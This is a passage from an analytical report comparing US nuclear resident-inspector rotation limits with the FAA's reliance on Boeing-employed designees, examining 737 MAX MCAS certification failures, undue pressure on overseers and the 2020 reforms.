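These averages measure inspectors' time in post so far, so someone who arrived last month counts as one month even if they go on to stay for five years. If every inspector stayed exactly five years and arrivals were evenly spread, the average would be 2.5 years. The actual averages were lower, particularly for ordinary residents, so many inspectors were probably leaving well before the limit. Some of the shortfall reflects promotions, as the NRC was filling vacant senior posts with ordinary residents, and some reflects a recent rise in departures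 that left the plants with many newcomers.

The share of residents leaving the programme each year rose from 11.0% in 1994 to 22.3% in the 1997 fiscal year, when 39 people left. Of these, 22 took other jobs at the NRC and 17 left the agency, only one of them to retire. If 22.3% left every year and everyone was equally likely to go, about 28% of a group of new residents would still be in the programme after five years, and about 17% after seven. The share still at their first plant would be lower, because some would have moved to other sites.

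The average resident in 1997 had therefore been at the plant for about 16 months, less than the 18 months of learning in the example above. The five-year limit can explain only a little of this. Vacancies attracted almost no applicants from inside the NRC, and the agency often sent recruits to plants within six months of hiring them, to finish qualifying on the job. A longer limit would have done little for a plant whose resident left after two years for a better job. It might have helped somewhat if residents were leaving early because they knew they would have to move eventually, but we cannot tell from the figures how common that was.

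Later figures also suggest that most departures have little to do with the limit. In the NRC's *Resident Inspector Demographics*, which covers 2007 to 2012, annual turnover fell from 46% to 13% among ordinary residents and from 26% to 14% among seniors, while the limit stayed at seven years. The NRC attributed the fall to the state of the economy and its own efforts to keep people. In 2007 nine sites had a qualified permanent inspector in post less than 90% of the time, and by 2012 none did.

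As turnover falls, however, more people stay long enough to reach the limit. By 2012 seniors had been at their current plants for an average of 3.6 years. That is slightly above the 3.5 expected if they all served seven full years, although the figure includes time that some had spent as ordinary residents at the same plant. The limit was probably starting to move some experienced seniors who wanted to stay. It therefore matters more when the workforce is stable and rotation is easiest than when the agency is badly short of inspectors.

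Staffing had worsened again by the time the commissioners chose ten years. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025, an improvement on previous years. Hanson may well be right that some people turn down these jobs because they don't want to move their families every seven years. But since the NRC once filled nearly all the posts under the same limit, pay and the job market probably matter more.

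### Second tours at the same plant

Before the NRC raised the limit, it had already made the limit easier to get around. An April 2024 revision of its inspection manual, which drew on the work of a group set up to improve recruitment and retention, let residents return to a plant where they had served. Under the rule in NRC (2025), a resident should not normally go back, but the head of a regional office could allow it after at least four years in other assignments. The regional head had to consider, among other things, whether other qualified candidates were available and whether the inspector could still be objective. A more senior official could approve a return after a shorter gap.

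Another factor was whether the plant's senior managers had changed since the inspector left. A change of managers is relevant if the concern is personal loyalty, because the inspector wouldn't know the new ones. It matters less if the concern is that the inspector has got used to the plant's standards, which can remain after the managers who set them leave.

The current chapter keeps the four-year gap but sets no separate limit for a second tour. On a natural reading, an inspector could now spend 20 of 24 years at one plant, by serving ten years, working elsewhere for four and returning for ten more. Few will do this, because most residents leave quickly. But those who do will be the ones most attached to the plant, who are the people a limit is supposed to catch.

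A complaint soon tested the 2024 rule. After a tour at one nuclear facility, an inspector had spent several years as an NRC engineer working on matters involving its operator, then become a resident at a neighbouring facility run by the same company. The complainant argued that so many years with one licensee broke the agency's objectivity rules. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) rejected the allegation, finding that managers had considered the factors in the new rule and were entitled to approve the posting. The investigators also found that the NRC's guidance was inconsistent, because the manual's chapter on objectivity still imposed a flat seven-year maximum while the revised chapter on inspections allowed exceptions. They warned that this could make inspectors appear to have conflicts of interest. Their findings concerned the rules and do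 not settle whether the inspector had become too friendly to the company.

The NRC resolved the inconsistency by deleting the flat limit from the chapter on objectivity and keeping the more flexible policy. Managers can now judge individual cases, much as GAO had wanted. But each exception weakens the protection that a uniform rule provides. Managers who are short of inspectors will also be tempted to conclude that an experienced volunteer is objective enough.

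### Fewer visits by outside specialists

The case for long tours depends on someone other than the resident also looking at the plant. Specialists from the regional offices do much of this work, visiting to inspect subjects such as engineering design, radiation protection and security in more depth than a resident can. In 2026 the NRC cut these visits while also lengthening tours.

In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026), the NRC's top staff official, proposed the 38% cut in routine inspection hours, arguing that plants had become safer. Since 2000, the yearly number of events that could have led towards a serious accident had fallen by about 60%, and emergency shutdowns had roughly halved. The agency had made a similar argument in *N+1 Resident Inspector Staffing Policy* (Travers, 1999), which cited a fall in automatic shutdowns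 when proposing to reduce the residents at two-reactor sites from three to two, which is still the normal number.

These figures are fairly good evidence, because a lenient inspector cannot hide a reactor shutdown. But they come from plants that the NRC was inspecting more heavily than it now intends to, so they do not show that the improvement will last with less inspection. One drawback King listed is that, without large team inspections, the agency might miss some hidden faults or take longer to notice declining safety.

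King's plan had residents join some inspections that visitors used to carry out alone. For example, two regional staff used to visit every two years to check how a plant retrains its reactor operators, and a resident from the plant can now replace one of them. Residents may also join engineering inspections and help with emergency planning and security. They have the time because the plan cut a net 232 hours a year from their own routine inspections, and they know where to look. But a visiting team that includes the resident is less independent of the resident's view of the plant, especially when the team has only two people.

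Herrera (2026), the commission's acting secretary, recorded that the commissioners approved the plan in March 2026 with two important changes. One weakened the outside check further. Engineering inspections had averaged 280 hours a year at each site. King proposed a 175-hour inspection every year, but the commissioners decided to hold it only once every three years, which averages about 58 hours a year, roughly a fifth of the previous amount. King expected a resident to be able to supply at least 40 of the 175 hours, which would leave the visitors no more than 135 hours every three years.

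The other change preserved a check that King would have removed. Every two years, a visiting team had examined how well each plant found and corrected its own problems. King wanted to give this work to the residents and send a team only where there was cause for concern. Over ten years, NRC inspectors had made 972 findings in this area, of which 12 were of more than very low safety significance, and the visiting teams had made none of those 12. This favours experienced residents, since daily inspections and follow-up of particular problems were better at finding serious faults. But the teams also gave the NRC a view of the plant that did not come from the resident. The commissioners kept the teams but cut two people from each, narrowed what they examine, and will send them every three years.

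The NRC has therefore reduced the outside check without removing it. Specialists will still visit and each plant will still have two residents, but a resident may now stay for ten years and will see fewer visitors. The commissioners ordered extra training for residents who take on specialist work, and a review of the new engineering inspections after two years. Training should help with the old worry that one person cannot know enough about a whole plant, but it will not provide a second opinion.

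Aird's self-assessment also gives some reason to doubt the safeguards the staff relied on when they recommended longer tours. The NRC rates itself each year on "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience", and in 2025 the result was red, the worst rating. Aird blamed the government shutdown late in the year and expected the measure to recover in 2026. That explanation is plausible, but it shows that a safeguard which depends on sending inspectors elsewhere is easy to lose when the agency is short of money or people.

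The commissioners also approved a higher threshold for recording faults. Under King's proposal, a fault in safety equipment generally counts as more than minor only if it has had an actual effect, such as making the equipment inoperable. If it only reduces the margin of safety, the inspector tells the licensee, which must still correct it, but does not record it as a finding in the public inspection report. One of the NRC's four regional offices formally declined to agree to the plan, and the recorded objection concerned this screening process. King expected the new threshold to reduce arguments over trivial faults and make inspectors more consistent, and it may do both. But a backup pump that is badly worn but still works would now usually count as minor, so the public reports would look the same whether a strict resident raised the wear with the plant or a lenient one let it pass.

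## The case against company-paid overseers: Boeing and the 737 MAX

Critics of company designees think that who employs an overseer matters much more than how long the overseer stays, which is all that a time limit controls. An employer controls an engineer's pay, workload and chances of promotion from the first day, so an authorized representative in their first year at Boeing has about as much to lose by angering a manager as one in their twentieth.

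Three unions representing FAA engineers, inspectors and other staff made this argument in February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, they warned that trusting a profit-making company always to make correct findings "contradicts human nature". The unions had an interest in keeping the work with government staff, but the incentive they described was real. The 737 MAX is an unusually well-documented test of their argument because the committee obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

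### From individual designees to a company unit

The FAA has relied on private engineers for more than 50 years. Under the older system, it appointed them individually as designated engineering representatives. Some worked for a manufacturer and others were independent consultants, but all of them dealt regularly with an FAA contact who supervised their work.

The FAA had also delegated some work to organisations before it created the ODA scheme in 2005. The new scheme, fully in place by 2009, combined the earlier arrangements, opened them to more companies and let those companies do more kinds of work. An experienced company could choose its own unit members with very little FAA involvement. Boeing came to manage a unit of about 1,500 people. Boeing managers and advisers stood between these people and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce how many questions reached the specialists.

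| | Individual designee at Boeing | Authorized representative in Boeing's unit |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid the engineer | Boeing | Boeing |
| Who made the appointment | The FAA | Boeing |
| Who supervised the work for the FAA | A contact at the FAA | Boeing's unit, which the FAA oversaw |
| Contact with FAA specialists | Regular | Limited, mostly through Boeing's managers and advisers |

Boeing paid its engineers both before and after the change, so comparing the two systems shows only what happens when the company also takes over appointments and supervision, not what difference a company salary makes.

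A former Boeing safety engineer who had served under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that the change removed an important check. The engineer said individual designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. That is one person's recollection, and the committee's research suggests that the FAA seldom carried out the threat. In one case, the agency refused to renew a designee's appointment more than three years after it first had concerns. Still, a rare punishment can deter people if it would end their careers, and under the older system it was the FAA that could impose it.

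The FAA had few people to watch Boeing's unit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that the office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. That is one FAA engineer for about every 62 members of Boeing's unit. The review also found that the office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with little certification experience. Twenty-eight specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities conducted the review under an independent chair.

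This office also handed more of the work to Boeing as the project went on. According to figures from the Transportation Department's inspector general, cited by the House committee, the FAA delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before certification, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%.

### What MCAS did and how it grew

In 2011, facing competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing decided to fit larger engines to its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines had to sit further forward and higher on the wing, which changed how the plane handled. In one steep, high-speed turn that the FAA requires manufacturers to test, the control column's resistance slackened as pilots pulled back, when it should have changed smoothly.

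Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the plane's angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. The plane had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS would push the nose down during normal flight.

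The first version of MCAS was for high-speed manoeuvres. Flight tests showed that the plane also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift, so in March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabilizer further. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the change. He later told the House committee that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

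Hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. In a letter to colleagues, DeFazio and Larsen, who chaired the committee and its aviation subcommittee, wrote that Boeing had at least twice justified the removal by saying that MCAS operated only "way outside of the normal operating envelope". MCAS activated within that envelope in both crashes.

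Boeing had a large financial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. It had agreed to cut the price of each 737 MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required pilots moving from the previous 737 to train in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and held options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million with this one customer.

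The FAA officials who agreed to change the manual did not know about the redesign until after the first crash. The office that oversaw Boeing did not know either, because Boeing had not updated its certification plans. Some FAA test pilots in Seattle did know, because they took part in tests that the redesign affected, but they did not tell the other offices. These pilots worked for the government, so a company salary cannot explain their silence.

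### One safety finding, from Boeing to the FAA

Before the FAA could certify the plane, Boeing had to assess how dangerous it would be if MCAS moved the stabilizer when it shouldn't. The more harm a failure could do, the rarer a manufacturer has to make it, so Boeing's assessment affected how many safeguards MCAS needed.

A Boeing engineer would work out the effects of such a failure, sometimes using simulator tests, and record them in an internal document called a coordination sheet. Boeing would then include a summary in its certification papers. If the FAA had delegated approval of a paper, an authorized representative's approval counted as the FAA's own; otherwise, an FAA engineer made the decision.

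| Stage | What happened with MCAS | What the FAA saw |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator test, November 2012 | A test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic" | Nothing, as far as the House committee could establish |
| Coordination sheets, 2015–2018 | At least six versions recorded this result | Boeing found no record of having shared them |
| Hazard assessment | Boeing sent a summary without the detailed analysis | The summary, too late to influence the design |
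| Approval of the safety documents | The FAA at first retained them, then delegated them to Boeing's unit | Its own engineers no longer made the decision |
| Redesign, March 2016 | Boeing did not update the certification plans | The overseeing office did not learn of it |

The ten-second result mattered because Boeing had assumed in its assessment that a pilot would respond correctly within about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which a pilot should have been able to correct. A slower pilot would have more to correct in a plane that was also gaining speed. Boeing wrote in its own documents that a pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond could not stop the plane from going dangerously fast.

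The four-second assumption came from FAA guidance for test flights, which allows about one second to notice a fault and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting these figures, and pointed to a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event. Test pilots are generally better prepared for failures than airline crews on routine flights, so one slow response in a simulator was a good reason to test the assumption further, though it didn't prove that most pilots would be slow.

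Boeing's calculation of how often MCAS could safely fail was also doubtful. It treated one MCAS failure as "hazardous", a step below catastrophic, so the chance could be no more than about one in ten million. Boeing assumed only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the plane would be in the relevant part of its flight range, which allowed the failure itself to be as likely as one in ten thousand. The review team considered this a non-standard use of a figure meant for choosing flight tests. If a false sensor reading could cause the same danger in ordinary flight, the one-in-a-thousand reduction would not apply, and a failure rate that looked just acceptable would be a thousand times too high.

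An FAA engineer who had seen the full analysis could have questioned both assumptions, but the engineers who oversaw Boeing never had the chance. The review team believed that Boeing would probably have had to make the design safer if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS. Nobody can be sure of this, and the FAA itself had written the guidance behind the four-second assumption.

Boeing's procedures made it hard for an authorized representative to take doubts to the FAA. Unit members had to try to settle a problem within the unit first. They could contact the FAA directly only on technical matters, to understand one of its documented methods for showing compliance, and had to give the unit a summary of the conversation afterwards. A representative who wanted to warn the FAA would therefore have had to go around Boeing's process or let colleagues find out.

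### What the authorized representatives knew

In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. They complained in a company database that every new "buzzword" cost Boeing and the airlines money, because it meant changing manuals and training. They warned in the minutes that if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was a new function, there might be "greater certification and training impact". The group planned to use the name MCAS only inside Boeing and to tell outsiders that the system was an addition to Speed Trim, an older 737 system. They asked an authorized representative whether this was acceptable, and the representative said it was.

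Boeing disputed the House committee's account of this meeting. In September 2020 one of its lawyers wrote that the team had decided to keep the name, and that Boeing employees had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS and called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden the existence of MCAS from regulators, and the FAA has described the software as part of the speed trim system. The representative may have believed that the description was accurate. But the minutes also recorded that it was chosen to avoid closer scrutiny. The FAA would have wanted to know that, and the committee found no evidence that the representative told it.

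Boeing's description of MCAS probably affected the FAA's work. According to the inspector general, Boeing presented MCAS early on as a change to Speed Trim that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA's engineers did not examine it in detail.

At least four authorized representatives knew about the ten-second simulator result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing said it had no obligation to share the documents, and the committee agreed, though it called the company's silence "inexcusable". The representatives may have thought the four-second guidance settled the question, or that the result was one of many details in a long document.

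Other representatives did raise concerns, but only inside Boeing. In December 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a test pilot had trouble controlling the plane's trim because MCAS kept activating. A representative then asked whether ordinary pilots could cope with this, and what would happen if the sensor gave false readings. Colleagues, particularly Boeing's test pilots, played down the concerns. Boeing concluded that there was "No real requirement violation" and made only minor adjustments to MCAS. The FAA never heard about the representative's concerns.

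After the same flight, another Boeing engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, unless a pilot kept countering MCAS and eventually ended up with the plane badly out of trim. Much the same thing happened in both crashes. In the first crash, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the pilots lost control. Boeing engineers had identified the danger but not recognised how serious it was.

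The last case concerns the AOA Disagree alert, which warns pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors give different readings. A software error tied the alert to an optional display, so it was inoperative on more than 80% of the 737 MAX fleet. Boeing missed the error in a July 2015 test and discovered it in August 2017, after airlines had begun flying the plane. An authorized representative agreed to delay the repair until 2020, when Boeing planned to introduce a new version of the aircraft.

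Boeing had delivered about 200 planes with the faulty alert by the time of the first crash. It drafted a notice to airlines but did not send it. Lion Air, whose plane crashed, received a manual that explained how the alert was supposed to work but did not mention the fault.

This representative had less excuse for staying silent than those who knew about the simulator result. The FAA's acting head told the committee that the plane could have met safety rules without the alert. But once the FAA had approved a design that included the alert, it had to work on every plane Boeing built. Boeing did not consider the alert critical to safety, so the representative may have thought a delay would do little harm. The FAA should still have made that decision, because the planes no longer matched what it had certified.

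### The survey and other signs of pressure

Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives in November 2016, when it was already doing most of the certification work itself. In the survey, 39% reported undue pressure and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the 737 MAX programme, told investigators they knew of the survey but did not see undue pressure as a significant problem.

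These percentages cover only the people who responded, and the committee does not give their number in its summary. Representatives who feared retaliation might have avoided the survey, while those with a complaint might have been more eager to answer. The committee also refers in places to "potential" undue pressure, so some respondents may have been thinking of situations that could lead to pressure, not of a manager who had interfered. The two figures may also describe partly different people. If everyone who feared reporting had also experienced pressure, about three-quarters of those under pressure were afraid to report it, but the true share could be much lower.

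The FAA interviewed members of Boeing's unit and also found a problem with undue pressure, which Boeing had to correct. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of such pressure too, and thought it might come from conflicting priorities and a working environment that did not support the FAA's requirements. In November 2018 the FAA began a formal action against Boeing over pressure on unit members, for reasons unrelated to the first crash. Boeing asked for three extensions, and the FAA rejected its eventual response. The FAA opened two further investigations into possible undue pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020.

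An employer can put pressure on an overseer without threatening him, by giving him two jobs that conflict. The Senate Commerce Committee described the case of Kucera, who was responsible for testing engines for the FAA to confirm that they met requirements. He was also supposed to prepare the same engines to pass. Kucera said that this "would cross a line that should not be crossed". He clearly still saw the two jobs as separate, but his employer had put him in a position where doing one well could mean failing at the other.

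### Identification or ordinary pressure?

In each of the House committee's cases, the FAA did not receive information it could have used. The representatives' behavior varied from case to case, as did the possible explanations for it.

| Case | Best-supported explanation | Evidence of identification with Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Describing MCAS as part of Speed Trim, 2013 | Conflicting duties | Possible, since the representative agreed with the plan |
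| Ten-second simulator result, known to at least four representatives | No duty to report | Unclear |
| Question about a single sensor, 2015 | No duty to report | Some evidence against it, since the representative questioned the design |
| Concerns after a test flight, 2016 | No duty to report, and reassurance from colleagues | Some evidence against it, for the same reason |
| Telling the FAA's overseeing office about the redesign, 2016 | Concealment or neglect by others at Boeing | None, since the committee blamed the company |
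| Delaying the AOA Disagree repair, 2017 | Conflicting duties | Possible, since the representative agreed to the delay |

Two of the five cases involving representatives are therefore consistent with identification, and two count somewhat against it. The fifth, the simulator case, is ambiguous. None of the five shows that a representative had come to judge safety by Boeing's standards, because the records usually show what the representatives agreed to or asked about, but not why.

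The 2013 case comes closest, because the representative knew the aim was to avoid greater scrutiny and apparently did not object. Someone who thought of themselves mainly as the FAA's delegate would probably have seen a problem with that. But a representative might also have agreed out of fear of Boeing's managers, or because they thought the only question was whether the description was technically correct.

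The committee also does not describe a specific threat that silenced any of these representatives. The evidence of fear comes mostly from the survey and the FAA's investigations, which cover Boeing's unit as a whole. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for identification, since many representatives reported pressure themselves and the FAA found problems when it investigated. But it does not establish that fear caused any of the failures over MCAS.

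The explanation best supported by the individual cases is that the representatives had no duty to report. This explains how they could stay silent without breaking a rule, but not fully why they chose to. The representative who raised concerns in 2016 might have gone to the FAA voluntarily if doing so had been easy and safe. Boeing's rules on communication made it difficult, and the survey suggests that many representatives would have worried about the consequences. Reassurance from experienced test pilots could also have persuaded an honest engineer that nothing was left to report.

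This record supports part of the case against company-paid overseers. As their employer, Boeing had influence over its representatives that it would not have had over FAA staff, and there is good evidence that many of them felt it. The record does not show whether employment matters more than length of stay, because the committee did not compare new representatives with long-serving ones. It also includes no similar group of engineers who did the same work on a government salary.

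### How three investigations judged delegation

Staff for the committee's Democratic majority wrote the House report. They often write like prosecutors, and they describe "regulatory capture" at the FAA as a cause of the crashes, which is a reason to be careful with their judgements about motive. There is less reason to doubt the events they describe, because the report quotes Boeing's own emails and databases and includes some of Boeing's objections. The staff also acknowledge that not every failure by a representative broke FAA rules.

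The Joint Authorities Technical Review had different limitations. The FAA commissioned it, and its members included FAA employees, though none who had worked on certifying the 737 MAX. They had about five months, and the FAA asked them to examine only the flight control system. They had less reason than the committee's staff to look for someone to blame, but perhaps more reason to be gentle with the FAA.

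The inspector general, like the FAA, is part of the Transportation Department, but had criticised the agency's oversight of delegation long before the crashes. In a November 2011 report, the inspector general warned that the ODA scheme had greatly reduced the FAA's role in approving the people who worked on its behalf. A 2015 audit found that the FAA had no reliable way to decide how many staff it needed to oversee companies, and that its inspectors often identified paperwork errors instead of serious safety problems.

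All three agree on the main facts about MCAS: the FAA delegated much of the work and did not understand the software well enough. The House committee relied partly on the other two, so its agreement is not fully independent. But the review team had examined certification records at Boeing and published its findings 11 months before the committee did.

The biggest disagreement is about whether delegation itself was at fault. The House committee considered the conflict of interest "inherent", because representatives depended on Boeing for their salary, benefits and supervision. The review team thought that even extensive delegation need not make aircraft less safe if the FAA was sufficiently involved, but that it had not been sufficiently involved with the 737 MAX. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, so moving the work to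 government staff would not have removed all of Boeing's influence.

The committee's charge of capture rests on stronger evidence of intent than most such charges. Carpenter and Moss's strict definition requires proof of intent, and the minutes from 2013 are direct evidence that some Boeing employees wanted less scrutiny and planned how to get it. It is harder to show how much difference the plan made, because the FAA also had too few engineers and its offices did not share what they knew. If the plan worked, it did so mainly by controlling what the FAA was told, which does not require anyone at the agency to take Boeing's side.

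The committee's and the review team's accounts also imply different remedies. If the salary was the main problem, a protected way to contact the FAA would help only somewhat, because a representative would still have to think about the next promotion. If the main problems were restricted communication and weak oversight, the FAA could fix them while leaving the engineers on Boeing's payroll. The 737 MAX case alone doesn't show which problem mattered most, because Boeing's representatives worked under all of these conditions at once.

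## The case for keeping company designees

Defenders of delegation blame the 737 MAX's failures on poor supervision. They think Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than government staff could have, and that the FAA's mistake was failing to stay in contact with them. They would keep the engineers on the company payroll and improve the FAA's supervision of them.

The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) gives the fullest official version of this argument, calling delegation "appropriate and effective" and warning against dismantling it. Elaine Chao, then the transportation secretary, appointed the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process after the second crash. An airline captain and a retired Air Force general led the committee, whose members met FAA staff, unions, trade associations and a large panel of Boeing engineers and test pilots over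 six months.

### Volume and expertise

When the committee reported, the FAA relied on about 7,500 designees and had about 1,340 people in its aircraft certification service. Boeing's unit alone had about 1,500 members, more than the whole service. Between 2013 and 2017 the service issued nearly 17,800 certificates and other approvals for designs, modifications, parts and equipment. It also issued 1,809 orders to correct unsafe conditions in products already in use.

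The FAA would probably need fewer than 7,500 people to replace the designees, because many of them also do other work for their employers. If they spend a fifth of their time on FAA work, the agency would need about 1,500 more staff, which would more than double the staff of its certification service. That would be expensive but possible. The committee wrote that a backlog would follow without delegation "or a significant increase in technical resources", so whether the FAA could handle the volume of work without designees depends mostly on what Congress is willing to pay.

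More funding would do less to solve the problem of expertise. According to the committee, certification experts in both the FAA and industry believe that government engineers gradually lose touch with new technology, even if they once worked in industry. GAO had a similar worry about knowledge lost when nuclear inspectors leave a plant, but government engineers risk falling behind in a whole field. The experts' belief is plausible, though the committee gave no measure of how quickly engineers fall behind.

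Designees' expertise also helps the FAA only if they share it, and Boeing's representatives apparently did not tell the agency about the alarming MCAS simulator result. An official who knew less about the software but had seen that result might have made a better decision.

The committee also defended the FAA's practice of delegating more work as a project goes on. Under the agency's guidance, its involvement becomes less valuable "when appropriate trust and designee capability exists". This makes sense if the design stays the same, but Boeing expanded MCAS four years into the project, so the FAA was delegating more of the work when there was something new to examine.

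Defenders can fairly reply that FAA staff also made serious mistakes. After the first crash, the agency estimated that the MCAS flaw could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds. The second crash came about three months later. DeFazio described the estimate at a hearing recorded in the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), and criticised the FAA for letting the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

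Delegation also has a long history. The government appointed its first aviation designees, who were doctors, in 1927. It added engineers after a 1938 law, and first delegated powers to a manufacturer as an organisation in 1956. In 1973 Congressman Jack Brooks complained that "the regulated are regulating themselves". The FAA's administrator replied that using the private sector's technical skills was a "practical necessity". The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, said the problems it had seen generally came from how the FAA ran the system, not from delegation itself. In 2012 and 2018 Congress told the FAA to delegate more. Aviation authorities in Canada and Europe also delegate in some form.

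The committee's account of history and foreign practice suggests that a large aviation regulator cannot easily do without outside engineers. But it does not favour Boeing's arrangement over the older system of individual designees. A critic could accept the whole account and still want the FAA to choose and supervise each designee.

The committee described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory", which may have helped people speak freely. But MarketBeat's *Group finds aircraft approval process safe despite crashes* (2020) reports that it did not examine Boeing employees' messages, some of which discussed concealing problems from regulators, because its charter did not cover them. The committee pointed to ways companies shield their units from commercial pressure, such as an online tool for reporting problems anonymously. It also admitted that business and safety priorities could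 still conflict, and urged the FAA and industry to deal with undue pressure. The next day, Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to Chao that the report "falls short", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell to Chao* (2020).

### What the accident rate can show

The committee's most impressive figure was the death rate on American airlines, which fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 fiscal year to 0.6 in 2019. The FAA was expanding delegation for much of that time. A fall of more than 99% would be hard to explain if company-paid designees had routinely approved dangerous aircraft, so the figures are good evidence against the claim that delegation makes flying generally unsafe.

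They are much weaker evidence that delegation makes flying safer. The FAA used designees both when the rate was high and when it was low. The committee credited a combination of better technology, training, procedures and oversight, which could have outweighed some harm from delegation. The comparison also starts from a bad year, when the ValuJet and TWA crashes killed 340 people within ten weeks.

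The rate also leaves out deaths on foreign airlines. With about a billion passengers a year, a rate of 0.6 means about six deaths. Both 737 MAX crashes happened in the 2019 fiscal year, but the 346 people killed were on Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines, so the rate did not include them. A fault in an American design could therefore kill hundreds of people without changing the number the committee used to show how well American certification works. After the crashes, analysts also searched American flight data for earlier signs of trouble and found no case of a 737 MAX 8 stabilizer moving out of control.

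A fairer test would compare how many faults later appeared in products approved by designees and in similar products approved by FAA staff. The FAA eventually ran a somewhat similar comparison in Boeing's factories, though not for aircraft designs.

### What the 2020 Act changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act kept company units but restored some of the FAA's control over the people in them. It also removed the FAA's earlier duty to delegate fully to companies, according to notes in the U.S. Code.

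| How pressure or silence could arise | Protection in the Act | How it is meant to help |
|---|---|---|
| The company fills the unit with compliant engineers | The FAA must approve new unit members | The agency can reject someone unsuitable |
| A member can reach the FAA only through company managers | FAA safety advisers deal directly with members | A member can discuss a doubt with someone outside the company |
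| A manager threatens a member | Supervisors who interfere face civil penalties | The manager takes a personal risk |
| A member's other duties conflict with work for the FAA | The ban on interference includes conflicting duties | The company has to keep the jobs apart |
| A member is afraid to complain | Members must report interference, and federal whistleblower protections cover them | Reporting becomes part of the job, and retaliation becomes riskier |

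The U.S. Code requires FAA approval for members selected since 1 January 2022. The FAA may let a company use a new member for up to 30 days while the agency decides. The company still chooses the candidates, so the FAA can reject a bad one but has to rely on the company to propose a better one.

The advisers resemble the FAA contacts that individual designees had under the older system. The advisers' value depends heavily on how many there are. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), written by its Democratic staff, cites the inspector general's finding that the office overseeing Boeing still had only 25 engineers and technical project managers. If each of them spent one hour a month with each of 60 unit members, these meetings alone would take more than a third of their working time. Congress had told the FAA to review whether it had enough experts,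 but the agency missed the September 2021 deadline.

The ban on interference is narrower than it may seem. The U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* bars supervisors at makers of large aircraft from interfering with members' work for the FAA. It defines interference as conflicting duties or "blatant or egregious" conduct, such as threats and harassment. A manager who berates a member for delaying a delivery would probably break this rule, but one who says nothing and later gives the member a smaller raise would be much harder to catch.

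The U.S. Code also requires members to report interference promptly. This helps members under pressure, but it would not by itself have brought the simulator result to the FAA, since the representatives who knew about it may have had no interference to report. Other parts of the Act address that failure more directly. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The agency must also check the assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates work on safety-critical design features, so it would have had to examine Boeing's four-second assumption.

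### What the expert panel found

The Act required the FAA to convene an expert panel on these company units within 30 days. The panel worked for almost a year and reported in February 2024, so it must have started about two years late. Its members included people from NASA, the FAA, FedEx and a pilots' union. Another member, Javier de Luis of MIT, had lost his sister in the second 737 MAX crash.

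De Luis described the panel's work at a Senate hearing, published as the Commerce Committee's *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (2025). The members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and thousands of survey responses, and interviewed 250 Boeing employees at six sites, from executives to the people who tighten bolts. No member dissented from the panel's report, which is reassuring given their different backgrounds.

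The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations, according to Aviation News' *FAA panel condemns Boeing safety culture*. The panel judged the way Boeing had put its safety culture into practice "inadequate and confusing". Boeing had described safety as its foundation, but the panel found no objective evidence of this in the documents the company supplied.

Boeing had by then restructured the management of its ODA unit. The panel considered this an improvement but found that the company could still retaliate against unit members, particularly through their salaries and the order in which it would furlough staff. PSL Hub's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024), a page on a patient-safety website, reproduces this finding. The panel added that the possibility of retaliation affected how well members could do their work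 for the FAA.

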